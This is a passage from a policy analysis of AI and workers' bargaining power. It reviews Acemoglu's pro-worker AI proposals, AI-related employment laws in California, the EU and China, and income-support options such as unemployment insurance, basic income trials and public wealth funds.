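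Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in tools like the last one. When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, a firm can profit from making them easier to replace, even if its output suffers. Developers then build what these firms want to buy, and their own business models and skills become tied to automation. Many AI researchers are also committed to building machines that surpass people at every task.

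They suggest nine policies, including equal taxation. The government could direct research grants toward AI that works well with people, drawing on its AI research spending, which was roughly $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024. It could also hold prize competitions for developers. Stricter antitrust enforcement would make room for companies that don't depend on selling to, or being bought by, a few large AI firms. Looser licensing rules would let nurse practitioners with AI tools do more of the work that doctors do now. The remaining proposals cover AI in health care and education, technical experts in government, a greater voice for workers, and legal protection for their expertise.

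### The objections

The economist Joshua Gans objects to a definition of pro-worker technology based on the value of expertise. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people a skill can fail to meet the definition. Universal schooling made the skills of people who could already read and write less scarce, yet few would call it bad for workers.

This is a strong objection to the definition. Acemoglu and colleagues call spreading skills mixed rather than harmful, but by their test literacy would be mixed too. That label can mislead, as their own figures on US taxi drivers and chauffeurs show. The number of drivers rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, largely because of ride-hailing apps, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. Relative to the average worker's earnings, the group's total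 earnings more than doubled. Established drivers lost rents, but newcomers gained an outside option that many evidently preferred to their other choices.

Acemoglu and colleagues call only one kind of technology clearly good, and its effects also change over time. Once mechanics have learned to maintain spacecraft with a training tool, the next version of the tool will bring them competitors. The researchers accept this and say it worries them less. Their licensing proposal is also leveling, since doctors would lose some of their rents to nurses. It may be a good policy, but their definition doesn't explain why.

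Another objection is that governments can't predict technology's effects on jobs well enough to choose the right technologies. AEI, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, argues this in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created new careers in financial analysis, but the number of accounting clerks fell by half a million as software took over their routine work. AEI also expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually, but this can take a long time, and British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century.

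Gans and AEI both ask what the market gets wrong. The best answer is that some workers earn rents, or wages above what their labor is worth elsewhere, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's evidence on past automation supports it. A firm that pays $27 for labor worth $20 elsewhere will buy machines that do the same work for less than $27, which wastes resources if the machines cost more than $20. The tax advantage of machines distorts the choice in a similar way. Governments can remove that advantage without judging any particular product, so the objection that they know too little to judge products has little force against this proposal. It also has little force against bargaining over wages and machines together, which leaves the choice to people who know the work.

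The argument about developers is weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that if better tools would earn more, a rival should eventually sell them. They also have only anecdotal evidence that the industry neglects such tools. They believe AI will usually work better alongside experts than in place of them, partly because it is unreliable, but that reason weakens as AI systems complete longer tasks without help.

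Governments can't avoid choosing which technologies to support in health care and education, because they already pay for much of the work. Public insurance covers 43 percent of US health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending. A federal program that began in 2009 helped raise the share of hospitals with electronic health records from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. Public money can thus spread a technology quickly, but officials may choose a poor one. Many doctors complain that the records fill their day with typing. Testing AI tools with nurses and teachers before paying for them nationwide would reduce the risk of a poor choice.

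## Legal rights for workers without a union contract

Almost nine in ten US employees have no union contract, so nobody bargains with their employer over AI for them. Any protection they have comes mostly from laws that each worker can invoke separately. Legislators in Europe and several US states have passed such laws since 2024, and California added a large group of them in September 2026. The laws' effect on bargaining power depends on what workers learn, when they learn it and how much a violation costs the employer.

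### What an individual right can change

Information helps a worker when the employer knows what its automation option is worth and the worker doesn't. In the earlier example, the worker who overestimated that option settled for 10 a day less than was available. Accurate information would have been worth up to 10 a day to that worker, but only if it had arrived before the two sides agreed on pay.

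Delaying a layoff gives the worker time and can cost the employer money. Suppose replacing a clerk with software would save an employer $100 a day. A law requiring 60 days' notice would cost the employer up to $6,000, about a sixth of the first year's savings. The employer can avoid most of that by giving notice while it is still installing the software. The clerk gets two months' pay while looking for another job, but v barely changes.

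A fine or mandatory severance pay lowers v directly, as severance clauses in union contracts do. This works only if workers can't waive the protection. If a job offer comes with a waiver, an applicant who needs the job will sign the waiver.

| Right | Law | Coverage | Start | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the employer uses AI | Illinois Human Rights Act | hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal | January 2026 | civil rights complaint |
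| Notice of layoffs caused by AI | California SB 951 | layoffs of 50 or more at sites with at least 75 staff | January 2027 | up to $500 a day for missing notice |
| Human check on dismissals | California SB 947 | most California employers | July 2027 | $500 per violation |
| Human review of automated decisions | EU data protection law (GDPR) | decisions made solely by software | May 2018 | up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
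| No AI that reads emotions | EU AI Act | workplaces, except for medical or safety uses | February 2025 | up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue |
| No AI that reads emotions | California AB 1883 | most California employers | January 2027 | up to $500 per violation |
| Control over digital replicas | California AB 2602 | contracts for personal services | January 2025 | clause unenforceable |

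### Notice of AI use and of layoffs

Illinois employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. Workers need to know much more than this to judge whether the AI could replace them.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that employers use to hire, promote, dismiss or evaluate people, or to assign tasks based on their behavior. Employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using one, have a competent person oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Those that violate these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Workers will also be able to ask what part the system played in a decision that seriously harmed them.

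An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The delay affects bargaining because employers can make a system part of daily work before they have to tell anyone about it. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

California's SB 951 became much narrower before it passed. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an early version would have required 90 days' notice when AI eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. It also would have given displaced workers the first chance at other jobs with the employer and required companies to announce when AI had led them to stop hiring. By June, the bill required 60 days' notice only for layoffs of 50 or more workers caused entirely by AI, according to an analysis published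 by Thomson Reuters (2026).

The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), keeps the existing 60-day notice before a mass layoff and requires employers to add details to it. If AI is a substantial cause, the employer must list the jobs AI is replacing, the functions it will automate and the type of system. The state will publish quarterly totals. A company that lays off 40 people, or doesn't replace workers who leave, doesn't have to report anything.

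Employers also decide for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first months. Some companies blame AI for cuts that have other causes, so California's totals could be too high or too low.

The law requires a state report on AI and hiring by January 2028, but companies won't have to announce hiring freezes. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would go further by making large companies report to the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI.

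### Explanations and human review

California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill, in 2025, covered hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it required notices for "even the most innocuous tools," HR Dive reported. Its successor, SB 947, dropped the advance notice and requires notice only after an employer has used the software, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026). Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026.

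Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker that the system was the main basis for the decision. The worker can then ask for a description of their data that the system used. The law doesn't cover pay, schedules or hiring.

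The review offers limited protection because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the result. Suppose a warehouse system flags a picker for dismissal for handling 60 items an hour against a quota of 80. A manager can open the scanner log, see 60 and confirm the dismissal. That would catch a broken scanner or mistaken identity but not an unreasonable quota. The Teamsters' contract with UPS requires direct observation or other evidence, which is harder to satisfy by just checking a log.

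The penalty is small too. If a proper review takes a manager an hour and costs $60, a $500 penalty deters an employer from skipping it only if the chance of being caught is above 12 percent. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue for an injunction and punitive damages, which could cost the employer far more. In these suits, once the state proves that the employer used the software, the employer has to show that it complied or didn't rely mainly on the software. This helps because workers can't see how managers reached a decision.

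Since 2018, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people a right to human review when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The best-known workplace case involved drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in several of the closures was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain those closures. That October, another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

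The EU's Platform Work Directive would settle such disputes sooner for people who work through apps. A person, not software, must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. This presumption could raise both b and the wage by bringing couriers under minimum wage and sick pay rules.

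EU governments had until December 2, 2026, to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Progress was slow in August, according to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, and the main Czech provisions were due to start only in January 2027. Germany had not published a draft by September 28, Eurofound (2026) reported. Directives generally don't bind private companies until they become national law, so couriers have little they can enforce if their government misses the deadline. The European trade union confederation ETUC (2026) had warned governments against "empty rights on paper."

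### Limits on surveillance

The clearest bans cover software meant to read emotions. The EU has prohibited it in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. California's AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer emotional states or collect data from the nervous system (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Another new law, AB 1331, bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

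Even the emotion ban may be hard to apply. Nicolle Pillion answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, a California health care company. She told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that her hoarse voice had made her struggle with software designed to score her empathy. Kaiser could argue that such a score measures how a call sounds, not what the employee feels. Employers could use the same argument to defend software that counts how often a cashier says please.

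The bans also leave out the tools that probably matter most for pay. A California Assembly analysis of AB 1883 describes employers analyzing body temperature, the frequency of bathroom visits and facial expressions captured by webcam, but the bill addresses only a small set of practices. Earlier drafts would have stopped employers from inferring union activity or analyzing how people walk. Employers may still log keystrokes, track locations and time each task, and this closer monitoring erodes the extra pay that loosely supervised workers receive. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said that much more remained to be done. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, first introduced in Congress in 2023, would go further by making employers disclose what they collect and stop monitoring people off duty.

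### Dismissals that employers blame on AI

California has banned replacing workers with AI in a few occupations. In September, Governor Newsom signed bills that bar the state university system from replacing faculty with AI and require public school staff to be people. These bans limit employers' ability to replace workers more than any notice requirement does, but they only cover jobs where the state is the employer or funds the jobs.

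Chinese courts have reached a broader result by interpreting an ordinary employment law. The Labor Contract Law lets an employer dismiss someone, with severance, after a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform. The employer must first try to agree on new terms with the worker. In three published rulings, courts have rejected the argument that adopting AI is such a change.

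A Hangzhou technology company paid a worker named Zhou 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month to check the output of language models. When AI took over the work, the company offered Zhou a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan and dismissed Zhou for refusing it. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the appeal court held that a major change typically means something like a merger or relocation, and that the pay cut made the offer unreasonable. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that arbitrators in Beijing ruled for a map data collector who had worked for the same employer since 2009. The arbitrators considered adopting AI a voluntary business decision whose risks the company couldn't pass on to staff.

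In the Guangzhou case, a company dismissed Wei, a graphic designer who had worked there for three years, after buying an AI drawing system. Arbitrators upheld the dismissal, but two courts overturned it, as 许 (2026) reports in *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿*. The company still employed designers for more complex projects and had never offered Wei such a job or any training. A company that had eliminated all its design work and seriously offered retraining would have had a better defense.

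These rulings weaken an employer's threat to replace people, but the payments are modest. Severance is one month's pay for each year worked, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it. Wei received about 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 the company had already paid. For a worker with three years' service, the doubling adds about three months' pay, which the employer recovers within months if the software is cheap. Workers can instead ask to keep their jobs, which would be a much stronger remedy, but Zhou and Wei sought money.

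The rulings also don't set pay for new hires. The company couldn't force Zhou to accept 15,000 yuan, but it could offer that salary to the next person it hires. If dismissals become expensive, companies may hire fewer people, a serious concern in a country where youth unemployment is about 17 percent.

It is unclear how far other Chinese courts will follow the Hangzhou ruling. The authorities have designated it a model for later cases, according to The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, is working on comprehensive AI legislation, Zhang (2026) reports in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify*. French law, by contrast, lists technological change among the valid grounds for economic dismissal, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*, though employers must first try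 to find the worker another position.

### Who owns expertise, data and voices

Dismissal law doesn't stop an employer from copying what a worker knows. Acemoglu and colleagues call the uncompensated use of people's work to train AI "expertise theft," a term that covers writing scraped from the internet and recordings of employees doing their jobs. They don't consider all AI training theft, but they reject the assumption that people should get nothing when a machine learns to compete with them. They want laws that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output, partly because people have less incentive to develop a skill if an employer can copy it without paying for it.

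They don't specify who would own what. In the United States, an employer generally owns the copyright in what employees write for their job, and copyright doesn't protect skills or methods. An insurer therefore owns an adjuster's claim files, but nobody owns the judgment the adjuster used to write them. A new right could let the insurer keep the files but require it to get the adjuster's permission before training a system to do the adjuster's job.

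In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that owning recordings of a voice actor didn't include the right to clone the actor's voice. The actor had made the recordings for a media company, which supplied them to a software company that used them to build a synthetic voice. The court awarded the actor 250,000 yuan.

Under California's AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a digital replica do work a performer would otherwise have done is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union representing them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's voices against unauthorized AI imitation. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. None of these measures would protect an accountant from software that imitates how they work without copying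 their voice or appearance.

An individual right to refuse would also leave most workers with little leverage. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 workers, each might accept $100 to be recorded and then lose $15 a day in wages. If the workers could license their data only as a group, they wouldn't accept less than the $3.75 million a year that they would lose together over 250 working days. Suppose the software saves the company $5 million a year, including the lower wages. Any fee between those two amounts would leave both sides better off, and splitting the difference evenly would give a fee of $4.375 million a year, or $4,375 per worker.

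The company's alternatives limit the fee. If contractors elsewhere could make equally good recordings for $1 million, the company wouldn't pay its own staff more than that. A collective license is therefore worth the most to workers whose know-how is rare, and the least to those in routine jobs that thousands of other people could demonstrate.

Music licensing offers one model for setting the price of work data. Songwriters license public performances through organizations such as ASCAP, which pay them largely according to how often their songs are played, and a federal judge can set the fee if ASCAP and a music user can't agree. Payments for work data would be harder to divide, because it is hard to trace what a system learned from one person's recordings. Paying by the hour recorded would be simple but would underpay the best workers. US freelancers who set a joint price could also violate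 antitrust law, from which employees' unions are largely exempt.

Payments so far have come mostly from licensing deals and lawsuits. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle claims over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement gives workers little support for demanding payment whenever AI learns from them.

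### How the rights work in practice

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an independent bias audit of software that largely determines whom they hire or promote. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation. Researchers at Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its software isn't influential enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't check that decision.

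The city received only two complaints in two years, according to a state comptroller audit published in December 2025. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they don't know to complain. The audit also found that city staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

Workers who know their rights often need an organization's support to use them. A British drivers' union supported the Uber case, which took more than two years to reach the appeal ruling. Under SB 947, a dismissed picker can see their own data but not how the employer treated colleagues with the same score. A union can compare many members' records, and a German works council can refuse a monitoring system before managers start using it. Both can also act for workers who are afraid to complain, even where a law such as SB 947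 bans retaliation.

The final version of AB 1883 doesn't let workers sue directly. The legislator who wrote the bill removed that right in a Senate committee, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes. That leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, the same officials SB 947 relies on. California's general law on labor penalties lets employees sue on the state's behalf in some cases, but courts haven't yet decided whether it applies to these bills.

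Unions also helped win these rights for people who don't belong to one. Johnson reports that unions told Newsom, who is expected to run for president, that his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support, and that he signed seven. SB 947 lets a union contract replace its rules if the contract explicitly waives them and contains its own protection from algorithmic management. Unions can therefore trade the statutory right for something their members value more, which individual workers can't do.

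### Employers' objections

Employers complain first about cost. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that requiring human involvement and corroborating evidence could limit the efficiency gains from automated tools. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) says that SB 947 burdens low-risk uses. The cost objection was stronger against the vetoed bill, which covered hiring and required advance notice. The final version adds perhaps an hour of work to a dismissal, which is a small cost compared with hiring a replacement. The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate, especially for a small firm without a lawyer.

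That uncertainty comes partly from the definitions. SB 947 covers any process based on data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists human judgment and materially affects people. It excludes calculators and databases, but a spreadsheet that ranks sales staff might count. The law also doesn't define "primarily," so a manager who looks at a score and two customer reviews can't be sure which rules apply. A narrower definition would be easier to follow, but New York's experience suggests employers would then decide it doesn't cover their tools. Published examples from the Labor Commissioner would help more than a narrower definition.

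Companies also worry about revealing how their software works. SB 947 avoids most of this problem by requiring companies to describe the worker's own data, not the algorithm. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of an automated decision. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the worker's right to an explanation and decides what the worker may know.

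## Income and ownership that do not depend on a job

Governments usually redistribute income to help people who have lost work, but money that a worker can count on without the current employer also raises b, the outside option, so it can raise the pay of people who never claim it. The Economic Policy Institute took this view in May 2026, when it named better social insurance, easier organizing and low unemployment as the best AI policy for workers. A program's effect on bargaining power depends largely on when it pays.

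### What a better fallback does to pay

In the baseline job, software that could earn the employer 30 a day lowers the wage from 75 to 60. The table shows what happens if the government then improves the worker's fallback.

| b | v | Surplus | Wage | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 80 | 30 | none | job automated | 30 |

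Raising b by 10 recovers 5 of the 15 that the worker lost to the threat of automation. No increase in b can recover the whole 15, because an employer who can make 30 with software won't pay more than 70. If b rises above 70, the worker does better by leaving, and taxpayers may have to support someone whom the job used to support. The limit of 70 also falls as AI gets cheaper.

The table leaves out how the government would fund a higher b. If it raises b to 60 by taxing each job 4 a day, y falls to 96 and the wage rises only to 63. If the tax applies equally to output from software, v also falls by 4 and the wage reaches the full 65.

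The table also assumes that the money stops when the worker takes a job. A basic income continues, so it adds the same amount with or without the job. With a basic income of 10, the worker in the first row has 70 with the job and 60 without it. The job is still worth 10 more than the alternative, so the wage stays at 60. A basic income can still help people with no savings, who might otherwise have to accept the first offer, but in the formula unemployment benefits do more to raise wages.

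Even unemployment benefits seem to have little effect on wages. The Austrian benefit reforms barely changed them, even at firms with flexible pay, although a survey suggested that Austrian employees knew what benefits they could claim. Jäger and colleagues found that wages rose by less than 0.01 for every 1.00 increase in benefits. The bargaining model predicts a much larger effect. Austrians who left a job could expect to spend only about a tenth of the following period on benefits, but higher benefits should also raise pay in their next job. An income guarantee close to full pay might raise wages more if, as some bargaining theories hold, a fallback matters only when it is good enough to take.

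| Proposal | Example | Proposed by | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | 75% of past pay for at least 26 weeks | unions, Senate Democrats | people out of work, and employees if quitters or strikers qualify |
| Wage insurance | half the gap between old and new pay | economists | people who lose a job |
| Shorter week | 32 hours for the pay of 40 | Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI | employees |
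| Basic income | $1,000 a month | mayors, advocacy groups | people without savings |
| Public wealth fund | about $13,500 a year per adult | Sam Altman of OpenAI | people without savings |
| Capital grant | $1,000 at birth | US Congress | almost nobody at this size |
| Employee ownership | a fifth of profits, paid in shares | Swedish unions | employees, if the shares carry votes |

### Unemployment and wage insurance

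Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act on October 23, 2026. It would let unemployment benefits last up to 52 weeks, instead of the current 26, when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). This trigger is meant for recessions, so it wouldn't lengthen benefits for insurance clerks whose occupation shrinks while the rest of the economy does well. Many of the other AI bills in Congress would set up training programs (CBS News, 2026, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*).

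A 2025 Senate bill would require states to replace 75 percent of a worker's past weekly earnings for at least 26 weeks, up to a maximum no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025). People outside the regular system, such as the self-employed and those looking for a first job, would get $250 a week, according to Capitol Releases. These payments would cost $13 billion a year for every million recipients. They would help the graduates whom employers have stopped hiring, and who now get almost nothing from unemployment insurance.

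Many people who could claim unemployment benefits don't. *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) reports that nearly 75 percent of people do not apply. An employer's unemployment tax generally rises when former employees collect benefits, so employers have a reason to contest their claims. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (Beech, October 2026), part of a series with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, called for higher benefits that last longer, wider eligibility, and employer incentives that don't discourage claims.

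Beech is wary of a separate program for people who lose their jobs to AI, because it would need its own eligibility rules and Congress would have to keep renewing it. NELP's *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026) also argues against adding a new system to the old one, citing the patchwork of programs that Congress created during the pandemic. Eligibility is a serious problem because employers may not admit that AI caused a layoff, as New York's layoff form suggests, so workers might have to prove it themselves.

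Raising unemployment benefits alone does little for Americans who still have a job, because people who quit generally can't collect them. PERI's *Solidarity Insurance* would extend benefits to people who quit over much worse working conditions, whether caused by AI or something else. Suppose someone who earns $1,000 a week needs 13 weeks to find a similar job. Quitting now costs them $13,000 in lost pay, but with benefits at 75 percent of pay it would cost $3,250. A call-center worker could then quit over a new monitoring system, and the employer would have to take that into account. It would be difficult to decide which changes are bad enough to qualify.

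PERI also proposes paying benefits to strikers. In the strike example, paying each striker 10 a day would raise the wage they could win by 5, enough to offset 10 a day that the employer earned with AI. Senator Adam Schiff's *Empowering Striking Workers Act of 2025* would start benefits 14 days into a strike, or as soon as an employer locks workers out or hires permanent replacements, according to Congress.wiki. Workers would get only four days of benefits in an 18-day strike like the one planned at Samsung, while the screenwriters would have gotten more than four months in their 148-day strike.

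*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez 2026) goes further and proposes that unions run jobless benefits and retraining, which would bring them into contact with workers across the country. Sweden, Denmark and Finland have long had union-linked unemployment funds and also have some of the world's highest rates of union membership. But such a system depends heavily on the government. In 2007 Sweden sharply raised the fees that many workers paid into the funds, and union membership fell from 77 percent of employees in 2006 to 71 percent in 2008.

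Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu combines it with longer benefits and retraining for workers displaced by AI. An earlier US program for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that the program got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself.

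Wage insurance protects income after a layoff but weakens the worker's bargaining position with the next employer. A worker who lost a $27 job and takes one at $20 would get $3.50 an hour from the program. If the new employer offers $18 instead, the program covers half of the $2 difference, so the worker has less reason to hold out for $20.

### Shorter working weeks

Unemployment insurance can also pay for shorter hours. Under a short-time scheme, an employer that needs 20 percent less work can cut everyone's week by a day instead of laying off one person in five, and benefits replace part of the lost pay. The 2025 Senate bill would raise the share replaced from 60 to 80 percent, according to PolicyRisk. A worker who loses $200 of a $1,000 weekly wage would get back $160 instead of $120. Short-time schemes keep everyone employed, but they suit a temporary fall in demand better than a permanent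 loss of work to AI.

Workers could share in the gains from AI through a permanent cut in hours with no cut in pay. In 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would lower the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years and bar employers from cutting pay. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests that employers and unions try a 32-hour week at full pay. If AI lets people do 40 hours of work in 32, workers would receive the whole gain as time off, rather than only the share β they would get under the formula.

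If output per hour doesn't rise, cutting the workweek from 40 hours to 32 at the same weekly pay makes labor more expensive. A worker paid $20 an hour for 40 hours earns $800 a week, which comes to $25 an hour for 32 hours. A machine that does the same work for $24 an hour wasn't worth buying before, but it is now cheaper than the worker.

In a British trial in 2022, 61 organizations with about 2,900 workers tried shorter weeks at full pay, and 56 of them continued afterward. But the organizations had volunteered, and the trial had no control group. Supporters also hope that shorter hours will spread work among more people, which would raise b for everyone. Chemin and Wasmer (2009) tested this idea after France cut its standard week to 35 hours. They compared most of the country with a region where local holiday rules softened the cut, and found no difference in employment.

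Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) recommends that firms decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up, instead of cutting jobs by default. That leaves the decision with the employer, so it gives workers no bargaining power.

### What people do with a guaranteed income

The best evidence on basic income comes from a trial in Texas and Illinois, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). Researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 percent.

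Recipients of the payments did not end up with higher pay or better conditions, which is evidence against the idea that a better fallback lets people hold out for better jobs. The researchers asked detailed questions about job quality and could rule out even small improvements, as well as wage gains of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely than the control group to have recently applied for a job, but they applied for fewer positions on average. They worked one to two hours a week less and mostly spent the extra time on leisure. Their earnings and other income, not counting the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group.

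This result is to be expected from a payment that continues whether or not someone works. A payment to everyone might force employers with unpleasant jobs to pay more, but the trial couldn't detect this because a thousand recipients spread across 19 counties are too few to make employers change what they offer. The payments also had an end date, which made quitting risky.

Smaller pilots give mixed results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reviewed 30 randomized US trials that reported employment. On average, the share of people with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points, but results from individual trials ranged from a fall of 19 points to a gain of 20. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, the share fell by an average of 3.2 points. Half of the trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average 37 percent of participants dropped out.

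Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on more than 40 pilots, and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs. The group campaigns for cash payments and funded some of the first pilots, while Corinth and Mayhew work at AEI, which favors free markets. The larger trials deserve more weight, partly because the group's count includes programs without a randomized control group. Many pilots ran while the job market was recovering from the pandemic, when many people would have moved into full-time work anyway.

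Neither review shows that cash gives people more bargaining power. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would also cost more than $3 trillion a year. Marinescu proposes using a tax on the digital sector to fund a small universal dividend, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Respondents with jobs saw offers of a guaranteed income that rose from 60 to 120 percent of their salary, and said at which point they would quit. About three-quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less, while one in five said they would stay even at 120 percent. Those who accepted an offer did so at 76 percent on average. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study.

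People who thought AI was more likely to take their job would quit for a smaller guaranteed income. Each standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with an amount two to four percentage points lower, or $20 to $40 a week for someone earning $1,000. A plausible reason is that a job that may soon disappear is worth less to keep. If so, guaranteed income would make these workers' threat to quit more credible just when they need it. But Jacobs cautions that the link may not be causal, since pessimistic people might both expect to lose their job to AI and accept less to leave it.

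The survey did not cover whether frightened workers would accept lower pay from their current employer, and its offer of permanent income was hypothetical. The people who would refuse 120 percent evidently value something other than pay, such as a sense of purpose, so an employer could probably cut their pay a good deal before they left.

### When the winners from AI can compensate the losers

Paying people who lose from AI is easier if AI makes the economy richer. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* works out when a tax on the workers who gain could fully compensate those who lose. In the simplest version of its model, one group does work that AI can replace, and the other builds AI and does work that AI can't replace. The table applies the model's formulas to two groups of equal size that both start at 100 a day.

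| AI productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders to keep the others at 100 | Tax on builders to split income equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AI begins to compete) | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

When AI productivity reaches 4, total income has risen from 200 to 250. A 25 percent tax on builders takes 50 from each, which brings each replaceable worker back to 100 and leaves each builder with 150. After that, the tax rate needed to keep replaceable workers at 100 falls, because builders' pay grows faster than replaceable workers' losses. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising.

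Retraining doesn't close the pay gap in this model. If some replaceable workers become AI builders, they earn more, but the extra builders make AI cheaper, which lowers pay for the remaining replaceable workers.

The scheme works only if total output rises and people work the same amount whatever the tax. The Texas and Illinois trial suggests that people who receive money work a little less, and highly paid engineers facing a 47 percent tax might move abroad. The scheme also depends on competition among AI companies, because a monopoly would restrict supply and keep part of the gain as profit. With the numbers in the table, a tax on that profit alone couldn't cover the losses until AI was about six times as productive as when it began to compete. Until then, the builders would have to pay as well.

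The model assumes competitive wages, so it leaves out bargaining. Workers who receive the compensation get their income back, but they have no way to insist on it if the government decides to stop paying.

### Funds, grants and shares

Ownership could provide income that doesn't rely on yearly transfers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a national fund in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year, and owners of private land would pay a 2.5 percent tax. Altman estimated that the fund could pay every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper also calls for a public wealth fund. Payments from such a fund would affect bargaining much as a basic income would, since people would receive them with or without a job.

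Since 1976, Alaska has put some of its oil revenue into a public fund, which paid each resident $1,606 in 2019. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work. But $1,606 a year is too little to let most people turn down a job.

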